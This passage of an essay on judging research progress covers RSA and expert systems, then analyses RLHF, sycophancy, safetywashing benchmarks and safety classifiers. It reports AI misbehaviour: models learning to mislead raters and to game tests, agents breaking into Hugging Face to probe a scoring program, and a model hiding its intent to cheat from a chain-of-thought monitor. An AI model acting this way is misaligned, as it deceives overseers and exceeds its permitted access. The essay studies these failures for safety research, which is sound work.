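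This result is encouraging for basic research, but it also means that patent citations are a poor way to find out what a grant was for. A citation raises the odds that a grant was about a disease by a factor of only 35/30, or about 1.2. Even knowing that a grant was about a disease wouldn't show whether it brought a cure any closer. Li and colleagues also caution that patent applicants cite papers to satisfy legal requirements, so a citation may not mean that the applicants drew on the paper's ideas. Their count misses other influences, such as a company's use of scientists who trained on public grants.

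### Number theory

Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is the standard example of research that was put to practical use only much later. In 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that nobody had found a warlike purpose for it or seemed likely to for many years. In the 1970s it became the basis of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the best-known scheme, RSA, in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, had found essentially the same method in 1973, but his employers kept it secret until 1997.

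A version with very small numbers shows how RSA works:

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 but keeps the primes secret.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. She publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7. These two work together because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
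4. To send her the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 31.
5. The receiver calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

The last step works because of a theorem Leonhard Euler published in 1763. By this theorem, if a number shares no factor with 33, its 20th power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. The 21st power therefore leaves the same remainder as the number itself. Anyone who knew that 33 is 3 × 11 could work out the secret exponent. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a way to find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

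By the 1990s, web browsers were using RSA to protect card payments. Someone who judged number theory in 1970 by its practical uptake would have missed more than two centuries of progress. The theorem behind RSA was already old when uptake rose suddenly after 1977, so the rise was not a sign of a recent breakthrough in number theory. RSA also depends on factoring remaining an unsolved problem, because a fast method would make the scheme worthless, even though it would be a great advance in mathematics.

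Number theory, like Lind's cure for scurvy, is a favourable example, so it cannot show what share of unused research will ever find a use.

### Should a field be its own judge?

Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, argued in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that the search for uses can get in the way of discovery. He gave most of the credit for radio to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them, though neither was trying to build anything. Guglielmo Marconi took the last step by making radio practical, but Flexner thought someone else would have done so if he had not. Flexner advised giving able people freedom and not asking what their work was for. He accepted that this would waste some money and support some cranks, but thought the discoveries were worth it. He also valued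 knowledge for its own sake, so he did not consider research a failure if no one ever found a use for it.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a different reason in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists in a mature field write only for colleagues who share their standards and do not have to defend those standards to the public, so they can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve with existing tools. Engineers and doctors often have to work on a problem because it is urgent, whether or not anyone is ready to solve it. Kuhn thought scientists' freedom to choose their problems largely explained why the sciences solve problems so quickly, and that a field that had to please outsiders would lose this advantage.

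Expert systems give this view some support, since at least one insider understood the field's position better than its adopters did. In 1984, when companies and governments were spending freely on AI, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who designed XCON) told a conference panel of his "deep unease" that inflated expectations would end in disaster. He described a possible collapse in which start-ups failed, sponsors left and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. Much of this happened within a few years.

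Insulation from outside judgment protects a stagnant field as well as a productive one. If members choose the problems, set the standards and judge the results, they can replace the central problem with easier ones and report steady success. Kuhn himself noted that members of almost any school, including theologians and philosophers, can see progress in their own group's work. A funder therefore learns very little from hearing that a field's members are satisfied with their progress, because they would probably say the same if the field had stalled.

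Insiders can also dismiss the work that later matters most. An AI textbook from 1983 gave two sentences to programs that learn by starting from a random network, and said that none had met with any success. According to Communications of the ACM, the major textbooks of the time left out neural networks. Today's AI systems descend from that work. The companies that bought expert systems were no better at recognizing its importance than the researchers who wrote the textbooks.

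A field's judgement of its own progress is more trustworthy when it states its problems publicly and its members can settle whether someone has solved them. Number theorists had known since the 17th century what would count as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and when Andrew Wiles announced one in 1993, referees found a gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. Mathematicians could tell that the finished proof was progress without asking anyone outside the field. A field that keeps changing its goals, or whose experts cannot agree on what would count as a solution, has a much weaker case for being the judge of its own progress.

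### A test for by-products

A judge can separate by-products from central progress by asking what would have happened without the progress:

1. Write down the central problem, in the field's own earlier words, and the period under review.
2. Find out which part of the result the adopters actually use.
3. Suppose that the field had made no progress on the central problem in that period. Would the adopters still have had this result, and would it have been equally useful to them?
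4. If so, count the uptake as evidence that the field produces useful things, and leave the estimate of central progress about where it was. If not, the uptake counts in favour of progress, and by more if the result would have been much less useful.

For kidney exchange, the answer to the third step is largely no, because coordinators would probably have arranged fewer transplants if matching theorists had not learned how to find good combinations of swaps among hundreds of pairs. For RSA, the answer depends on the period. The scheme could not have existed without Euler's theorem, but it would have worked just as well if number theorists had made no progress in the 1960s.

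The test can change an estimate a great deal. The funder of landslide research gave the railways' routine use of warning software a likelihood ratio of 3, because she thought it had a 60% chance of happening if the field had made progress on the central problem and a 20% chance if it hadn't. Suppose she finds that the software is mostly an alarm for heavy rain. Railways would have wanted that even without progress on the central problem, so she raises the 20% to 55%. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and her estimate of the probability of progress rises only from 20% to 21%.

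She could then look for a use that depends on the central problem. Perhaps a few railways close particular lines in dry weather because the software predicts that a certain slope will fail, and their records show that these predictions are usually right. If the chance of finding this is 12% with progress and 1% without it, the ratio is 12 and her estimate rises from 20% to 75%, so these few railways would be stronger evidence than all the others together.

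The third step requires judging events that never happened, and people will disagree about it. Writing down the problem first at least stops them from defining it to suit the result. The case for calling XCON central progress is much stronger if the aim of expert systems research was to automate specialists' work than if it was the aim set out in the Dartmouth proposal. Alignment researchers similarly disagree about whether RLHF addresses their central problem or an easier one.

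A by-product may still be a good reason to fund a field. A Victorian official who wanted fewer deaths from cholera would have been right to pay for sewers, whether or not he believed the miasma theory that foul air caused the disease. But he would have been wrong to rely on that theory in the next epidemic, when he might have needed to shut off a water supply that had no smell.

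## What the adoption of RLHF by industry shows

AI companies have adopted RLHF more widely than any other product of alignment research. Applying the test for by-products to RLHF means determining what adopters use and whether they would have had it anyway. This requires knowing what the method does to a model and how well it worked when OpenAI first built a commercial product with it.

### How RLHF works

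Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. OpenAI hired about 40 raters and trained the model in four steps:

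1. Raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between two answers.
3. Engineers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score.
4. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No person had to judge the answers in this step.

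The reward model's scores predict people's choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores higher, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. The engineers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so if both answers are wrong, the one raters dislike less still gets the higher score.

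The reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything they compared. A training algorithm that looks only for high scores can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point:

reward = score − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the starting model)

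Suppose an answer scores 2, and training has raised its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The probability has grown by a factor of 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 and the reward is 2 − 0.46 = 1.54. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 and the reward falls to −0.3.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The method came out of a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Results on the Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The most striking success was a simulated robot that learned to do backflips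 without anyone having to write a formula for a good one. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The experiments were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. But when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the game-playing program sometimes learned only part of the task. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies.

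OpenAI then moved to language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, needed only 5,000 comparisons to make the company's GPT-2 model write more cheerful or more vivid prose. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but nobody had told the raters to mark it down, and some apparently looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

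Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had more success in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), after training their raters more closely and checking their work. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. The team also trained several models against the same reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

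InstructGPT applied RLHF to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 for. The table gives the main results from Ouyang and colleagues.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference, at the same size | Preferred 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
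| Answers to trick questions that were both true and informative | About twice as many |
| Toxic text after an instruction to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text when the user asked for it | Much more |
| Bias in two standard tests | No significant improvement |
| Translation and some reading tests | Somewhat worse, even after a partial fix |

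Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The results on harm were much weaker, partly because OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first during training. The finished model usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm.

Ouyang and colleagues are careful to say whose preferences InstructGPT learned. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They followed OpenAI's instructions and had to guess from the prompt what a customer wanted. InstructGPT therefore matched one group's judgement of what users intended. This is close to the easier half of the definition of alignment, while the harder half concerns work that people cannot check.

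In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF on conversations. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with the method.

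Three of the four companies have ties to the original research, so they are not fully independent adopters. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind developed the method, and former OpenAI staff, including two who co-wrote the 2017 paper, founded Anthropic. Meta comes closest to being an outsider adopting someone else's result.

### Preference training in 2026

Companies have since changed almost every part of the process. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a version in which an AI system does some of the comparing, guided by written principles. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Strictly speaking, direct preference optimisation is not RLHF, so a count of RLHF's users in 2026 will depend on whether it includes methods derived from RLHF.

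The larger change is training on answers that a program can check. A maths problem may have a known solution, and code can be tested, so no rater has to say which attempt looks better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of how it did this for its R1 model. The company used automatic checks for maths, programming and logic, and reward models fitted to human preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

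Developers publish few details of their latest training, but it makes sense to divide the work between preference training and automatic checks. Preference training remains useful for matters such as tone, refusals and open-ended advice, where there are no correct answers to check against. Automatic checks have replaced it in much of the training on technical problems. But they work only for tasks where results can be checked reliably, so they have not made the harder half of the alignment problem any easier.

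### Christiano and Habryka on the value of the work

Paul Christiano, who worked on all four of the papers from 2017 to 2022, defended the research in 2023. He had always expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on human judgements was too expensive, and had little interest in how it might fail once it worked. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study those failures and try to fix them.

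Christiano also pointed out that more ambitious proposals need the same parts as RLHF. In one of them, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge and learn from the judge's decisions, so a team that cannot train a model on human judgements cannot test it. But he rejected the assumption that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He thought researchers should have to argue, case by case, that their work addresses an important failure.

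The history gives his argument some support. Researchers found the copied summaries, and the point at which higher scores meant worse writing, by building systems and studying how the systems behaved. Before that, they could only have predicted such problems. But the benefit would have been much the same if no company had ever sold a product based on the method, so it gives little reason to treat commercial adoption as a sign of progress.

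Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with alignment researchers, replied that the work had done serious harm. In his view, RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners by saying offensive things, and RLHF made chatbots easier to sell by giving companies a way to control this. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

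Christiano thought this gave the method far too much credit. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and it ran on a much better model than the original GPT-3. People were bound to notice sooner or later how good language models had become. The two men disagreed less once Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano could probably accept $10 billion of that, since it would be only 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka guessed more like 8 to 16 weeks.

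These numbers are rough guesses about something nobody can observe. Both men expected companies to want RLHF for commercial reasons, which matters more for judging uptake. Christiano thought someone would have developed it once it became profitable, and Habryka thought it was profitable from the start. Suppose industry had a 95% chance of adopting RLHF if alignment researchers were making progress on their central problem, and a 90% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio would be less than 1.1, so adoption should raise someone's estimate of the chance of progress from 20% to only about 21%.

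### Could companies have managed without it?

Christiano's case rests partly on his view that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so companies would have had useful chatbots without RLHF. Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough test of this. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people, along with the model's own answers that raters had given full marks. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

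The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because the two models may have differed in other ways. OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so text-davinci-003 may have learned from better examples. Both models also relied on human ratings, so the comparison can show only what reinforcement learning added to a simpler use of people's judgements. A model trained with no human feedback would probably have done much worse.

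Ordinary test questions may also miss what companies care about most. A chatbot that helps 99 users and threatens the hundredth can be a commercial disaster. Habryka gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. He guessed, as an outsider, that the model had been trained without RLHF, but others in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

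The InstructGPT experiment was a cleaner comparison because both versions started from the same GPT-3. About 73% of the time, raters preferred the version with RLHF to the one that had only imitated good answers, which corresponds to a difference of 1 between their Bradley-Terry scores. That is a clear gain, and larger than Christiano's remarks suggest. But the version with RLHF had also learned from far more human judgements. A fair test would have spent the same amount of money on extra examples for the other version to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run such a test for summaries but could not afford it.

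On this evidence, companies would probably have had a usable chatbot without RLHF, though a worse one. These comparisons bear on RLHF's commercial value, but none tested whether a model pursues its users' aims when they cannot check its work. Raters also tend to prefer models that are more capable in general.

### Rewarding what looks good

Some critics accept that RLHF is useful but think it cannot solve the central problem, because it rewards answers that look good to an evaluator. If a wrong answer looks better than the right one, RLHF will favour the wrong answer, and more training will make this worse.

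The size of the effect can be surprising. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible result of training with the drift penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give a confident wrong answer or a hesitant correct one, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the wrong answer a score 0.41 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the wrong answer after training are about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time, compared with the 60% of cases in which raters preferred it. The example shows how training can turn a slight bias among raters into a consistent one in the model, although actual training usually stops well short of this theoretical limit and a larger β would weaken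 the effect.

Several experiments suggest that raters do make such mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, so the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, where it seemed to be holding the object.

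The most direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

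RLHF's developers saw this difficulty early. Stiennon and colleagues said in 2020 they were particularly interested in extending the method to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. So claiming that RLHF had solved the central problem would go well beyond what its developers said when companies began to adopt it.

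It is harder to show that no version of the method could work. Christiano considers it an open question whether evaluators with good enough AI assistants could keep up with the systems they judge. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on unaided evaluators who have only a few minutes, which is a narrower conclusion than the critics draw.

### Which limits still hold

Casper and colleagues collected 23 problems with RLHF. They called 13 tractable, meaning that better versions of RLHF could deal with them. They called the other ten fundamental, meaning that developers would have to avoid them by using another method or make up for them with other safety measures. They describe the line between the two groups as soft. The table shows the state of some of these problems in 2026.

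| Problem in 2023 | Casper and colleagues' label | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters get tired and make simple mistakes | Tractable | Eased where AI systems or automatic checks do some of the judging |
| People cannot judge very difficult work | Fundamental | Still holds, except where a program can check the answer |
| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | Still holds, as studies of flattery show |
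| One reward model cannot represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Still holds wherever training combines everyone's judgements into one score |
| A model can exploit flaws in its score | Fundamental | Still holds, and also affects automatic checks |

The fourth problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a single score can only favour the majority, and the minority's view looks like noise in the data.

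Comparisons can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a rater always values type A answers at 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worthless. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, even though the rater's own valuations of B average 4, four times the value of A.

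Automatic checks avoid the raters' errors but introduce others. Tests of code, for example, can verify only the behavior they cover, so a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. The robot hand failed in the same way when it learned to satisfy its rater without doing its task.

### The GPT-4o update

A problem of this kind reached ChatGPT's users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, praised obviously bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

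OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, but a few expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not cover sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the company released the update.

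OpenAI had almost everything that is supposed to make an adopter a good judge, since it had a great deal to lose and could see within days how millions of people responded. But it measured their approval, which flattery increases. A hospital that counted quiet wards as a success of lobotomy made a similar mistake. OpenAI corrected its error quickly because the model's flattery was so crude that users complained about it in public. More skilful flattery might have received the same thumbs up and no complaints.

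The episode is weaker evidence against RLHF as a whole. According to OpenAI, the existing reward signal had limited flattery until the new one weakened its influence. This suggests that whose approval a company trains on matters a great deal, and that trained raters following instructions are a better guide than users responding to compliments.

Sycophancy continued after the withdrawal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its models by user satisfaction and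 repeat use would therefore have rated the sycophantic model higher.

This evidence does not prove that RLHF is the main cause of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues note that models are already sycophantic before RLHF, and that RLHF has failed to remove the problem and sometimes makes it worse. They consider it unclear how much of the sycophancy RLHF causes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious failure happened in July 2026, during a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

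METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

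OpenAI helped invent RLHF and had been training language models with it for seven years. An attack like this would have been very unlikely if the methods companies had adopted could reliably keep capable systems within the limits their developers intended. Suppose its chance was 2% if the methods were reliable and 40% if they were not. Someone who had put the probability that the methods are reliable at 50% should then lower it to about 5%.

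METR's findings describe what the agents did and what they seemed to be after, but do not trace this behaviour to any one stage of training, so they do not show that RLHF caused the attack. The agents' interest in the scoring program may have come from training on automatically checked tasks, where a model can score higher by learning how the checker works, but that is speculation. The barriers around the test also failed, since the agents could reach one another and an outside company. Better security might have prevented the attack even with the same training.

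The attack is also weak evidence about whether preference training helps, because the training might make such behaviour much rarer without preventing it. Suppose the attack had a 30% chance of happening if the training helps and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the training helps would still think it 43% likely after the attack. To learn more, researchers would need to run the same test on similar agents without preference training.

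## How to separate safety value from commercial value in an adopted method

AI companies have commercial reasons to adopt many methods that safety researchers develop, as the dispute over RLHF shows. Three checks help separate a method's safety value from its commercial value: whether its measured gain differs from a gain in general capability, whether the adopter gives anything up to use it, and whether the adopter uses it at a strength that works.

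### Does the gain differ from general capability?

More capable models do better on most tests, including some that researchers designed to measure safety. A company can therefore train a larger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety. This is safetywashing, which means presenting gains in capability or usefulness as gains in safety. To find out how many tests allow it, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with a single score for their capability:

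1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. Each model's value on this component is its capability score.
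3. They ranked the models by capability score and then by each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models with no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

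Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If the same models rank 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 on another safety benchmark, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is −10%.

Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they note for comparison that the maths sections of the two main US college admission tests correlate at 81.5%.

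| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in 80 short conversations, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
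| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to RLHF, because both measure the kind of preference that RLHF trains models to satisfy. By the 67.5% standard, MT-Bench resembles the capability benchmarks more closely than they resemble one another. A company whose model rises in either ranking has shown that people like the model, which may only mean that it is more capable.

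Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues attribute it to companies that want good publicity and to applicants who describe capability work as safety work to win grants, but also to a habit of labelling whatever well-known safety researchers produce as safety research.

### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation across models is evidence about a benchmark. Assessing a method requires comparing the same model with and without it, and a benchmark that is useless for comparing different models may still work for this comparison.

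The Brier score, for example, is a common test of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. It is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose model A always states 90% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its score is 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9², or 0.05. Model B always states 60% confidence and is right exactly 60% of the time, but its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. B is perfectly calibrated but scores worse because fewer of its answers are right. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. If engineers change how a model states its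 confidence without changing its answers, though, a better Brier score does reflect better calibration.

On this kind of comparison, the results for RLHF are mixed. Raters much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but InstructGPT did slightly worse on some standard tests, so its gain was not simply a gain in general capability. It was still more useful, however, and usefulness has commercial value. A method can therefore pass this check and still have been adopted for commercial reasons.

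A property can matter for safety even if it improves with general capability. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is safer if the model knows more pharmacology. Ren and colleagues would largely agree, since their argument is about where to spend effort. They think that if truthfulness improves whenever companies build larger models, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will still have. Better scores on a property that improves with capability are therefore weak evidence that safety research caused the improvement, even when the improvement is valuable.

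The causes of the correlations are also uncertain. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if capability alone did not improve safety. A low correlation could come from a noisy benchmark, and Ren and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a benchmark's quality. Some negative correlations follow almost by definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

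### Newer models

The models in that study date from early 2024 or before, and correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that some tests of resistance to misleading text measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly track overall performance.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The findings held when the team analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later.

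One example is BBQ, a test of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model.

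Refusal followed a different pattern, in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company can raise its refusal score without making the model more capable, by making it refuse more requests of both kinds. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so some correlations may reflect the scoring method.

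The evidence is less settled for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a 60% correlation with success at customer-service tasks, but a −44% correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the team expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation moved to −16%, but the results were too uncertain to show whether the relationship had changed. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a −64% correlation across seven models, disappeared when the team compared 18.

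Wang and colleagues also describe scoring rules that can give a weak model a high safety score. On one benchmark, AgentHarm, an agent earns credit for every harmful task it does not complete, whether it refused or tried and failed. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models they compared on it, but this small model got only 30% on a hard science test with four choices per question, so incompetence may explain part of its safety score. On another benchmark, where models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

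*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The newer studies therefore support the warning about safety scores, but not a general rule that safety rises or falls with capability.

### Does the adopter give anything up?

A method that makes money will spread whether or not it makes anything safer. If a company accepts a loss to use a method, profit is a less likely motive, so the adoption is better evidence that the company expects a safety benefit. It is not evidence that the company is right, since people also pay for useless precautions.

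Anthropic's classifiers are separate models that read a user's request and the main model's answer, and block material that could help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. In the company's test of an early version on 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic described a version that adds about 1% to computing and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

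Accepting the drawbacks of the early version would be stronger evidence about a company's motives than accepting those of the later one. But the later version is clearly better, and other companies are more likely to copy it. The drawbacks a company accepts therefore help explain why it adopted a method, but they are a poor measure of the method's value. These classifiers address misuse by customers, so they are not evidence that a model pursues its developers' aims when nobody can check its work.

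OpenAI's restraint over the chain of thought is closer to that problem. The chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out and carried on cheating.

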